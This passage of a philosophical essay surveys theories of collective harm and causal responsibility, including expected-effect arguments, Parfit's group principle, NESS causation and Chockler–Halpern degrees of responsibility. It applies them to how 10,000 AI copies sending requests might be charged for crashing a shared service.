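Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept the T-shirt case but deny that the chicken market is like it. They start with the effect of a large increase in demand. If Americans bought a million more chickens, scattered across the country over a week, the price would rise a little, so some other shoppers would buy less. One empirical estimate is that, on net, 0.76 extra chickens are raised for each extra chicken bought, or 760,000 for the million.

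Let E_n be the expected number of extra chickens raised when people buy n more. The effect of the million purchases is the sum of a million single steps:

E_1,000,000 = (E_1 − E_0) + (E_2 − E_1) + … + (E_1,000,000 − E_999,999)

This is a telescoping sum, like the one for the copies above. The steps average 0.76, so they can't all be smaller than that. If your purchase has almost no expected effect, some other purchase among the million must have a larger one.

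Isaacs and colleagues give two reasons to think that your purchase isn't unusual. In their parity argument, they claim that the expected effect of one purchase shouldn't change much when up to a million others join it. Spread across the country, a million extra purchases in a week come to fewer than three chickens per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells products from more than a thousand. The first purchase could be thousands of times less effective than a later one only if it mattered enormously whether this shop sold three more chickens, or what was happening in thousands of distant shops.

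The uncertainty argument does without this smoothness. Production may respond to demand in jumps as large and irregular as you like, provided that you don't know where on the curve you are. Suppose your belief about US consumption in 2022 is a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens with a standard deviation of 10 million. Isaacs and colleagues measure how concentrated such a belief is by its tightness t, the probability that falls within an interval of a given length around the peak. For an interval of a million chickens, t is 0.04. They prove that

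E_1 ≥ E_N/N − b × t

where N is the length of the interval and b is an upper limit on the effect per chicken of buying N more, whatever the starting level. With b set at 2, one purchase leads to at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 extra chickens. If all totals within a million of each other were equally likely, the steps would cancel exactly and a single purchase would have the full average effect. The term b × t is the most that can go missing because the belief isn't perfectly even.

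They also have an answer to the point about slack. Suppose one shop orders exactly the number of chickens it expects to sell, and another always orders a thousand more and throws the surplus away. The second shop's orders still rise and fall with sales in the same way as the first's. If messages between shop and farm get lost, the effect of one purchase shrinks in the same proportion as the effect of a million. Since a million purchases do have a large effect, the messages can't all be getting lost.

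This seems to me the better argument for chickens, because it starts from a measured response to large changes in demand. Little of it applies to the public service. Going from 7,000 requests to 8,000 does no further damage, so there may be no large-scale effect to attribute in part to a single request. The parity argument also depends on having many shops. Isaacs and colleagues say that real markets are closer to a world with a million retailers than to a world with one, but the running example has only one service.

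### Thresholds that someone has placed

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden also defends the expected-effect argument against Budolfson. He argues that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them, and that a rarer threshold will generally have a larger effect when someone crosses it. Budolfson's ranchers may keep the same number of cattle this year whatever the price, but lower profits leave them less capital next year and may persuade a few to leave the business. The T-shirt case works because it specifies both the sales history and the exact trigger. Nobody, including industry experts, has the equivalent information about the world's chicken farms.

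Hedden concedes that someone who knows neither the demand nor the threshold might still know that the two are far apart, because whoever set the threshold meant them to be. He sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls world output. But a public service often has a single operator, who chooses its capacity with the expected load in mind. A copy that knows this has reason to think demand is far from the threshold, even without figures for either.

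Hedden himself raises two objections to the claim that expected value settles every case of this kind, one of which involves infinite numbers. In his example, infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to heaven if finitely many flip theirs and to hell if infinitely many do. One more flip can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's chance of making the difference is exactly zero. Hedden doubts that we have any firm view about what people should do in this case, and it doesn't arise for 10,000 copies.

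His other objection concerns outcomes that are hard to compare. It builds on Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, who each flip a switch that raises the voltage through a victim by an amount too small to notice. Hedden argues that some flip must still make the pain worse, since a chain of exactly equal pains can't lead from none to agony. But suppose each flip also changes the kind of pain, from throbbing to burning and back. Two neighbouring states might then be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. If so, no flip would make things worse, and the victim would still end in agony.

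Uncertainty also lets the argument work in this case. Suppose one of n torturers thinks the number of others who flip is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. Each intermediate state then has a 1/n probability whether or not this torturer flips. Flipping only replaces a 1/n chance of the mildest state with a 1/n chance of the worst, and those two are easy to compare. Hedden grants that this conclusion may not hold if the torturer thinks some numbers are more likely than others.

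### Too weak or too strong

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises a different objection, that judging acts by their expected effects gives the wrong verdicts whatever the numbers are. Ms. Lavish drives an SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun and constantly flies on holiday. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, walks or cycles nearly everywhere, and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, their expected effects are identical. Either the expected harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, and Lavish does nothing wrong, or it is large enough, and Green does wrong by driving to her rare hike. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

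The verdict may well be too weak, because someone else's emissions would cross any climate threshold a moment later anyway. The philosopher John Broome has replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a moment's difference could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to help as to harm, so the two possibilities cancel out. She allows a small chance of real harm if global emissions peak just as they reach a threshold, since nobody else would then have crossed it later.

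The same difficulty affects any service with continuing traffic. In the running example, the requests arrive together and there are only 10,000 of them, so holding back the pivotal one prevents the failure. If requests kept arriving, holding one back would only delay the failure until the next one came.

An impact penalty is less open to the worry that the verdict may be too strong, because it penalizes an action without declaring it wrong. A copy incurs the penalty once for each request it sends, so a copy that sends a thousand requests incurs it a thousand times. Nefsky rejects a similar reply, that Green merely does wrong less often than Lavish, because Green doesn't seem to be doing wrong at all. Nefsky's alternative is an obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time. For copies, that would mean a quota of requests instead of a penalty on each one.

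Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, think that the literature has good answers to both sides of the dilemma, and that Nefsky's account faces a similar one. Their main argument is that people have to choose between joint efforts, such as organising a union or arguing with strangers on social media, and so need some measure of where a contribution would do the most good. They conclude that the reasons to contribute must be proportional to the expected benefits, whatever else one thinks matters.

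They do agree with Nefsky about one of her cases. Three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 bill, one has a $10 bill and one has a quarter. The quarter can't buy another bar, so its owner has little or no reason to put it in. An expected-effect charge treats a copy the same way if the copy knows that the service will fail regardless.

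### How wide the belief must be

A copy's expected effect is close to the average only if its uncertainty about the total number of requests is large compared with the distance between thresholds. A variant of the running example shows how large. Suppose the service runs on ten servers and loses one for every 1,000 requests, and each loss does 100,000 units of damage. With 10,000 requests, the damage is again 1,000,000 units, or 100 per request. Suppose also that the copy's belief about the total is a bell curve, centred either on one of the middle thresholds or halfway between two of them.

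| Standard deviation of the belief | Expected harm if centred at a threshold | Expected harm if centred halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| 50 requests | 800 | practically 0 |
| 250 requests | 160 | 43 |
| 500 requests | 101 | 99 |

If the standard deviation of the copy's estimate of the total is half the distance between thresholds, the charge is close to the average effect wherever the copy's best guess falls. If the standard deviation is a tenth as large, the charge depends almost entirely on where that guess falls.

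Independent choices alone give a copy a belief about the total number of requests that is roughly as narrow as the one in the top row. For 10,000 copies that each send with probability p = 0.6, the standard deviation is 49 requests. For a million copies it is 490, a much smaller fraction of the total. A wider belief therefore has to come from uncertainty about what the copies have in common, such as the value of p. With 10,000 copies, a copy that thinks p could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9 has a standard deviation of more than 1,100 requests.

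Hedden notes that the more a person learns about the thresholds and other people's behaviour, the smaller the expected effect of their act is likely to become, except in the rare case where the total really is at a threshold. A copy that can read a live count of requests is therefore back to counting only the marginal effect of its own request.

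## The case for judging copies as members of a harmful group

If a copy knows that the other 9,999 will send their requests, its marginal effect and its expected effect are both zero. Some philosophers accept this and still think the copy does wrong, because it belongs to a group of copies that together bring the service down.

Parfit (1984) made the case for this view in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He began by agreeing with the marginal view that an act harms or benefits people only by making them worse or better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, or could save ten other people alone. If the five rescuers share the credit equally, joining counts as saving 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the miners would survive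 without the fifth person, so joining would save no one and leave the ten to die.

### Two killers and a thousand torturers

Suppose that X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. By Parfit's definition, neither of them harmed the victim, because he would have died anyway. Parfit kept this definition but argued that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. X and Y both acted wrongly, because the victim would have lived if neither had fired.

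The harmless torturers of the last section come from the same chapter. In the old days, each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together left the victim in severe pain. Under the new system, each torturer presses one button, which turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

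Parfit considered two explanations of why these torturers still act wrongly. Each may act wrongly because he adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which in total is as much suffering as before, or because he belongs to a group that inflicts severe pain. Parfit thought that pain could get worse without anyone noticing, but he recommended the group explanation as less controversial. He imagined a torturer who comes to work alone on a day when the victims, from natural causes, are already in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would cause. Parfit knew many people who thought that this man could press his button without doing wrong. If they are right, only the other torturers' participation can explain why the same press is wrong on an ordinary day.

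When a service is certain to fail anyway, only the group explanation can show why sending it another request is wrong, because the extra request adds no damage, whereas a torturer's button adds a little current. Parfit's principle covers members who know the facts and expect enough others to act, so it doesn't apply to a copy that doesn't know other copies exist.

### Which copies are in the group

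If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man X and Y shot would also have lived, but nobody thinks Astaire helped kill him. Parfit therefore defined the harming group as the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is X and Y.

The test can also clear someone who did the killing. In another of Parfit's examples, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then does something that saves another person's life but, as a side effect, kills the poisoned man painlessly. Y does this only because the man is about to die anyway. Without X's trick the man would have lived, so X alone is the smallest group, and Y isn't in it.

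In the running example, the smallest group that could have saved the service has 4,001 members. Any 4,001 copies would form such a group, so there are about 10^2,921 possible groups, and the test gives no basis for choosing one over another. Parfit noticed the same problem in a version of the mine rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. Later in the chapter, he treats everyone who contributes to an oversized group as a member of it, and says that nobody has a moral reason to join a helpful group that is already large enough.

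Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, discusses two ways to repair the test. The simpler is to accept that every group tied for smallest does harm. Each copy belongs to at least one of these groups of 4,001, so each is a member of a harming group. The philosopher Neil Feit instead merges the tied groups into one, which here contains all 10,000 copies.

The two repairs disagree when some copies send more than others. Suppose one copy sends 4,001 requests and 5,999 others send one each. The heavy sender could have saved the service alone, so it is the smallest group and the only culprit under the tied-groups rule. A group that includes both the heavy sender and a light sender is larger than it needs to be. A group of light senders alone would need at least 4,001 members to save the service, which makes it larger than the pair made up of any one of them and the heavy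 sender. Feit's rule also includes the light senders, because 4,001 of them could have saved the service without the heavy sender, and no fewer could.

### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Lawyers have approached the problem by asking what counts as a cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough for the result, and that would not have been enough without it. A copy's request passes this test because, together with any 5,999 others, it is enough to bring down the service, and those 5,999 alone are not. The same is true of every copy's request, so all 10,000 are causes. Fred Astaire's dancing is not a cause of the shooting victim's death, because any set of events that was enough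 for the death with his dancing was also enough without it.

The set can include only events that came before the result. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, describe 51 people who shovel garden waste into a lake until the rising water drowns Robinson on his island. If Tom is one of the 51 and the other 50 would have drowned Robinson anyway, Tom overdetermines the death. If Tom starts shovelling after Robinson has drowned, he has no part in the death. So if the requests arrive in a queue and the first 6,000 cause the crash, the last 4,000 are not among its causes.

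Under the NESS test, each copy is individually a cause of the failure. Another possible view is that only the requests taken together caused it. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) calls these positions individualism and collectivism, and defends individualism with the case of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. Which position is right depends partly on one's theory of causation. Only the pair of throws counts as a cause if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, but each throw counts if a cause is something that guarantees the effect under the laws of nature.

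Schaffer argues that each throw does everything we expect of a cause. Someone who sees only one of the rocks in flight can predict that the window will break. That rock is enough to explain why the window broke, and a harder throw would have broken it more forcefully. A judge wouldn't let a vandal off because another rock arrived too. The philosopher D. H. Mellor had objected that causes must make their effects more likely, which neither throw does if the other is certain to break the window. Schaffer replies that some causes make their effects less likely. If a vandal with a weak arm throws first and so stops a stronger vandal from throwing, the window is more likely to survive, but the weak throw may still break it.

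Most of this doesn't carry over to a single request. Either rock could have broken the window alone, but one request can't bring down the service. Someone who knows only that one copy sent a request can't predict or explain a failure. The 10,000 copies can't even form two separate groups that could each bring down the service, since that would take 12,000 copies.

The UK Supreme Court case *FCA v Arch* (2021) is much closer to the running example. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, brought it as a test case about insurance for businesses that lost income during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses caused by disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that local infections had not caused a business's losses, because the government would have imposed its March 2020 restrictions even if there had been no infections within 25 miles of that business.

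The judges agreed that the government probably would have acted the same way, and that in the vast majority of cases an event is not a cause if the result would have happened without it. But they refused to make this a minimum requirement. They gave the example of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. Nobody's push was necessary or sufficient, but the judges thought it absurd to conclude that no one's actions destroyed the bus. They accepted the trial court's analysis that all the Covid-19 cases in the country were "equal causes" of the national restrictions.

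The insurers' test would have led to the strange conclusion that the cases in England caused nothing. The regulator produced a map showing that about 20 circles, each with a radius of 25 miles, cover almost all of England, and the insurers could have applied their argument to each circle in turn.

According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the Court of Appeal has since applied the ruling's test in *COVID-19 BI Litigation* (2024) to policies that cover disease at the premises themselves. But in these cases the courts only had to decide whether insurers must pay. Under a much older rule that the Supreme Court cited, an insurer can't refuse a claim just because an uninsured cause also contributed to the loss, so the judges didn't need to work out how much of the restrictions each infection had caused.

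### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky, whose objections to expected-effect reasoning appeared in the last section, offers another way to connect one act to a joint result. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, quotes her version of a case from Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little to change how he feels. Nefsky denies that any single pint could be the one that makes the men feel better. Her critics object, much as Hedden did about the torturers, that if so, the pints together could never relieve anyone's thirst. She replies that this is an instance of an ancient paradox about heaps of sand, which everyone has to confront.

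In a 2017 paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, Nefsky argued that a pint can still help. In her account, an act can help to bring about a result if it could be part of what causes the result and if, when the person acts, the result might still not happen, at least partly because too few people act in this way. Pouring in a pint meets both conditions while the men might still go thirsty for lack of water, but neither if the cart is already full.

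Nefsky's account and the expected-effect view can disagree about the public service. Suppose all the copies follow a common signal, and one copy thinks it equally likely that about 3,000 or about 8,000 others will send requests. Its chance of being pivotal is practically zero, so its request has almost no expected effect. But the service could still survive or fail, and if it fails, that will be because too few copies held back. On her account, this copy can therefore help by holding back. A copy that is certain all the others will send requests can't help, because the service will fail whatever it does. Under Parfit's group principle, that copy's request would still be wrong.

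### The two factories

Some researchers on responsibility in AI systems use a stricter test than any of these. They hold an agent counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome only if it could have guaranteed a better one, whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give an example in which neither agent meets this condition. Two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other might dump its waste. So if both dump, neither is responsible. The same is true if only one dumps, even though the fish would have lived if that factory had not.

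Jiang and Naumov call the set of such outcomes the responsibility gap. If the 10,000 copies all decide at once, every possible failure of the service belongs to this set, because no copy can stop the other 9,999 from sending.

One remedy is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, as Parfit does. Jiang and Naumov warn that this can create a "circle of blame" and spread responsibility too thinly. They prefer to have the agents decide in a known order, each seeing the earlier choices. If factory A holds back and factory B then dumps, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live. But A could have guaranteed, by holding back, that someone would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. A third factory may bring in third-order responsibility.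 They prove that if n agents each act once in turn and the outcome is bad, at least one agent is responsible at order n or lower.

Suppose the 10,000 copies decide in turn and all of them send. Under this definition, each of the first 6,000 is responsible at order 4,001, the number of copies that would have had to hold back to save the service. The last 4,000 are not responsible at any order, because by their turn the service can't be saved. The order measures how remote each copy's responsibility is, but Jiang and Naumov don't convert orders into amounts of blame.

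### What to charge a member

One clear advantage of a penalty based on membership over the marginal charge is that the state in which every copy sends and the service fails would no longer be stable. Suppose every copy that sends a request pays a fixed charge of more than 5 units whenever the service fails. If all 10,000 are sending, a copy that stops loses 5 units but avoids the larger charge, so it stops even though the service stays down. Others do the same until 5,999 are left, when the service recovers and the charge falls to zero. The charge is wasteful only if the other copies don't respond to it, for instance because another company runs them, since the copy that stops then gives up 5 units without restoring the service.

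But the group view doesn't determine how large the charge should be. If the copies know how many others are sending, anything above 5 works. If they don't, the amount matters a great deal. With a charge of 100, a copy holds back when it thinks the chance of failure is above 5%. With a charge of 1,000,000, it holds back when the chance is above 1 in 200,000. The larger figure treats each copy as if it had caused the whole failure, and the total charged would be ten billion. The smaller one is the average effect, but Parfit's argument about the miners was directed against exactly this kind of equal share. (The next section turns to attempts to derive a number from how far each copy was from being pivotal.)

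Membership is also all or nothing. A copy is in the harmful group if 6,000 requests arrived and it could have saved the service by withholding its own, and it is equally in the group if 10,000 arrived and 4,000 other copies would have had to withhold theirs too. If copies send different numbers of requests, a member that sent one has the same status as a member that sent a hundred.

A broad enough test can also cover contributors who seem harmless. The Supreme Court noted that scholars disagree about whether a teaspoon of water added to a flooding river is a cause of the flood. Wright thinks it is, and asks what we would say if a million people had each added a teaspoonful. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, suggests that an act can be wrong because it could cause harm together with other acts that people might perform. He is writing about gradual harms like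 the torturers', not thresholds. If his suggestion is applied to the public service, all 5,999 requests in the best possible state would seem to be wrong, since each could have contributed to a failure if more copies had joined in.

Parfit's test has the opposite fault when substitutes are available. Venkatesh discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job developing weapons and knows that another chemist will take it if he refuses. Suppose a control program likewise starts a new copy whenever one declines to send. Even if 4,001 copies declined together, their replacements would bring the service down, so no group of the original copies could have saved it. Under the NESS test, all the original copies would still be causes.

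The most basic objection is that harming people together doesn't obviously make each person's act wrong. Spiekermann attributes this objection to the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, and notes that Frank Jackson accepts the marginal verdict even for two assassins, provided that each was certain to shoot whatever the other did. Barry and Øverland don't try to refute this position, but they identify a problem with it. If someone could still rescue Robinson by imposing a burden on others, it seems fair to impose more of it on the people shovelling waste than on an uninvolved neighbour. Similarly, an operator trying to keep the service up could reasonably block the 10,000 copies before blocking unrelated users, even though each copy's marginal effect is zero. The operator could make that decision from a list of the copies, without measuring each one's contribution.

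Parfit himself gave up the group principle. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough. He now held that, judged by the actual facts, X and Y act wrongly together but neither does so individually. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to fire. For 10,000 copies acting on the same instruction, the closest equivalent to that agreement is the decision to give them all the instruction, which a person or company usually makes.

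## The case for degrees of responsibility

The group test gives a copy the same status whether 6,000 requests arrived or 10,000. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases. The more things that would have to change before an agent's action decided the outcome, the lower that agent's degree of responsibility.

### From a 6–5 vote to an 11–0 vote

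The calculation needs a structural model, which is a list of variables and equations for how some of them depend on others. For eleven voters choosing between Mr. B and Mr. G, the model has a variable for each vote, a variable for the winner, and an equation that sets the winner by majority rule. Changing one vote and solving the equations again shows what would have happened if that person had voted differently.

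If Mr. B wins 6–5, changing any one of his six votes makes him lose, so all six voters are pivotal. If he wins 11–0, changing one vote doesn't change the result. Chockler and Halpern therefore use a broader definition of cause, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which also tests whether an action would matter under contingencies, in which some other variables are different. If five of the eleven had voted for Mr. G, any one of the other six votes would have decided the election, so each of the eleven votes for Mr. B counts as a cause of his victory.

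Let k be the smallest number of changes that makes the agent pivotal. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

or 0 if the action is not a cause at all. In the 11–0 vote k is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote k is 0, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, and the five who voted for Mr. G have 0. If the vote were 1,001–0, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

Not every contingency is allowed, because otherwise people whose acts had no effect would count as causes. In the stone-throwing example, Suzy's stone breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But the definition also requires that the outcome still occur when any step between the act and the outcome is reset to its actual value. Billy's stone actually hit nothing. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's stone still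 hits nothing, the bottle stays whole even though Billy threw, so his degree of responsibility is 0.

Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on a modelling choice. If the modeller can hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone hit nothing, Suzy is pivotal without any changes and her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that this means supposing that Billy, an accurate thrower, misses. If the model excludes that possibility, Suzy is pivotal only if Billy doesn't throw, and her degree is 1/2. The same choice arises when the copies' requests arrive in a queue. The last 4,000 copies have a degree of 0 either way, while each of the first 6,000 has a degree of 1 under the first choice and 1/4,001 under the second.

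### What each copy scores

A copy is pivotal only if exactly 5,999 others send requests. When all 10,000 requests arrive together, 4,000 of the other 9,999 copies would have to be switched off to make one copy pivotal, so each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/4,001. The table shows how this degree changes with the number of copies.

| Copies that send | Others to switch off (k) | Degree of each copy | Sum of the degrees |
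|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 6,001 | 1 | 1/2 | 3,000.5 |
| 7,000 | 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 1/4,001 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 94,000 | 1/94,001 | 1.06 |

A copy's degree of responsibility never reaches zero, but it shrinks as redundancy grows. The degrees also don't add up to one. The smallest group that could have saved the service has 4,001 members, and each copy's degree is an equal share within one such group. The degrees add up to about 2.5 because there are enough copies to form about two and a half of these groups.

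A designer could turn the degree of responsibility into a penalty by multiplying it by the damage. Each of the 10,000 copies would then be penalized about 250 units for a gain of 5, so copies would stop sending until 5,999 remained, as they do under a fixed penalty for membership. Unlike the fixed penalty, this one rises as copies stop, to 999 units each when 7,000 are still sending and 1,000,000 each when 6,000 are.

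The measure is built for outcomes that either happen or don't. If each request did 100 units of harm regardless of the others, a copy's degree of responsibility would depend on how the designer described the outcome. It would be 1 for "the damage reaches 1,000,000", 1/4,001 for "the damage reaches 600,000", and 1/10,000 for "there is some damage".

The plain formula can also give the same degree of responsibility to copies that contribute very different amounts. Suppose one copy sends 100 of the 10,000 requests and the others send one each. Every copy's degree is then 1/3,902, because the large sender becomes pivotal once 3,901 small senders stop, and a small sender becomes pivotal once the large one and 3,900 other small ones stop. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the variables weights. An agent's degree is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight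 of the others that have to change to make it pivotal. With requests as weights, the large sender's degree becomes 100/4,001, a hundred times that of a small one.

### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility assumes the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for an agent that acts without knowing them, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

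Blame can be judged by beliefs other than the agent's own. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a patient with high blood pressure dies from it. The doctor is not to blame given what he believed, but he bears a great deal of blame given what he would have believed if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if a copy should have looked up a live count of requests, a designer could judge it by that count even if the copy never checked it.

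For the public service, blame is the average of 1/(k + 1) over the possible numbers of other senders, counting 0 for any number at which the service survives.

| Belief about the other 9,999 copies | Chance of being pivotal | Degree of blame for sending |
|---|---|---|
| Each sends with probability 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
| Each sends with probability 0.7 | about 10^−100 | 0.001 |
| Every total is equally likely | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
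| All are certain to send | 0 | 0.00025 |

A copy that is nearly certain the service will fail has almost no expected effect, but it still has some blame. In these four rows, the blame multiplied by the damage ranges from 250 to 37,000 units, always more than the gain of 5. This product would be less than the gain only for a copy with good reason to think that the service would keep working.

### When no single request is a cause

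These results depend on the definition of cause, which has since changed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) no longer lets a contingency change other variables, only hold them at their actual values. One reason for the change was that, in a 17–2 vote, the older definition made the two people who voted against the winner causes of the victory if the ballot included a third candidate, even one with no votes.

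Under the modified definition, no single vote in the 11–0 election is a cause. Any six votes together are a cause, because changing all six would reverse the result, and each of those votes is only "part of a cause". For the public service, any 4,001 requests together are a cause of the failure. These sets are the smallest groups in Parfit's test.

Read strictly, this would bring the problem back, because anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0, so all 10,000 copies would have 0. But *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes Halpern's own suggestion that "part of a cause" can stand in for "cause" under the new definition, and uses that reading when it compares the two versions. On this reading, the degree is one divided by the number of requests in the smallest cause, which is again 1/4,001.

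The definitions still give different results for unequal contributors. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it took 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause under every definition. If it took 80 kg, only A is a cause under the modified definition. Under the older definitions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 30 kg, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing.

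That detail can make a large difference for copies. Suppose again that one copy sends 4,001 requests and 5,999 others send one each. If the heavy sender could only have sent all its requests or none, a light sender becomes pivotal only after 4,000 other light senders stop, so its degree of responsibility is 1/4,001. If the heavy sender could have sent just one request, that single change makes every light sender pivotal, so the degree is 1/2. Weighting by requests gives 1/4,001 in both cases.

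### Counting sufficient sets

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) measure each agent's share in causing an outcome. They start from the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. For each agent, they list every set of performed actions that was sufficient for the outcome and count the sets that would not have been sufficient without that agent's action. They then divide each agent's count by the total for all agents, so that the shares add up to one.

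Braham and van Hees illustrate their measure with a committee of five that adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. Member 1's vote is necessary in 11 of the sets of votes sufficient for adoption, and each other member's vote is necessary in 3. The shares are therefore 11/23 for member 1 and 3/23 for each other member. They also tried counting only sets with no superfluous members, as many legal theorists prefer. Member 1 then got 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, which seems wrong because member 1 could have carried the proposal alone.

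The shares of 10,000 identical copies must be equal, so each copy is responsible for 1/10,000 of the damage. That is 100 units, the same as the average effect. Braham and van Hees point out that Chockler and Halpern's degree instead measures the extent to which there are other causes.

Braham and van Hees also considered what happens when contributors merge. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin, any one of which would have killed the fish, so each firm has 1/3 of the causal contribution. If one firm buys another and keeps dumping both toxins, counting by firm would give the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although nothing in the river has changed. They therefore count each act of dumping separately and add up each firm's shares, which gives the merged firm 2/3. By the same method, a company that ran 7,000 of the 10,000 copies would have 70% of the causal contribution.

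They distinguish that figure from responsibility. In one of their cases, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner, and a senior officer who could have countermanded the order stays silent. The two have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is more responsible because of his authority. It is also disputed whether causal contribution comes in degrees at all. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) take up that question again in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*.

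### How people share responsibility

Psychologists have compared the 1/(k + 1) rule with ordinary judgments. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, start from the excuse that acting differently wouldn't have helped. They showed 21 people two goalkeepers who had both dived the wrong way. One could have saved the shot by diving the right way, while the other faced a shot that was out of reach. Fourteen people blamed the first goalkeeper more, seven blamed both equally, and nobody blamed the second more. So the excuse reduces blame but doesn't always remove it. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also describe research in which a victim was first poisoned and then killed by someone else. People rated the killing as the more important cause, although the poison had already made death almost certain.

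In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) review two earlier team experiments. In one, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. When several players' results were each enough for the team to win or lose, the more changes it would have taken to make a player pivotal, the less credit or blame people gave that player.

That could simply mean people divide a fixed amount of responsibility by the number of players involved. The other experiment tested this with a game in which each player had to click on a moving dot enough times before a deadline. A team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. Suppose A failed and only one player succeeded. If that player was C, A would become pivotal after one change (D succeeding), so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it was B, A would become pivotal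 only after three changes (B failing, and C and D succeeding), so A's degree is 1/4. Three players failed in both cases, but people blamed A more when C had succeeded, as the rule predicts.

Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 online participants to rate how critical player A was to various teams before anyone had played. The participants then saw results for nine sets of team challenges and rated A's responsibility for each. When A's place in the team stayed the same, the ratings followed the rule's order. A's average rating was 48 when two changes were needed to make A pivotal, 58 when one was needed, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was already pivotal. The ratings fell less steeply than they would under the rule, which would put the first two at a third and a half of the pivotal ones.

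Criticality also mattered. In two situations where A's degree was 1/2, the average ratings were 25 and 66, and the higher one was for the team in which A was more critical beforehand. The criticality ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a simple formula that gives 1 to a player whose success is indispensable and 1/n to each of n players who can replace one another. Criticality could outweigh pivotality. When everyone failed, people held A more responsible in a team where all had to succeed than in one where a single success was enough, although A was pivotal only in the second team.

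| Rule used to predict responsibility ratings | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 |
| Pivotal or not | 0.74 |
| 1/(k + 1) | 0.77 |
| Criticality and pivotal or not | 0.89 |
| Criticality and 1/(k + 1) | 0.90 |

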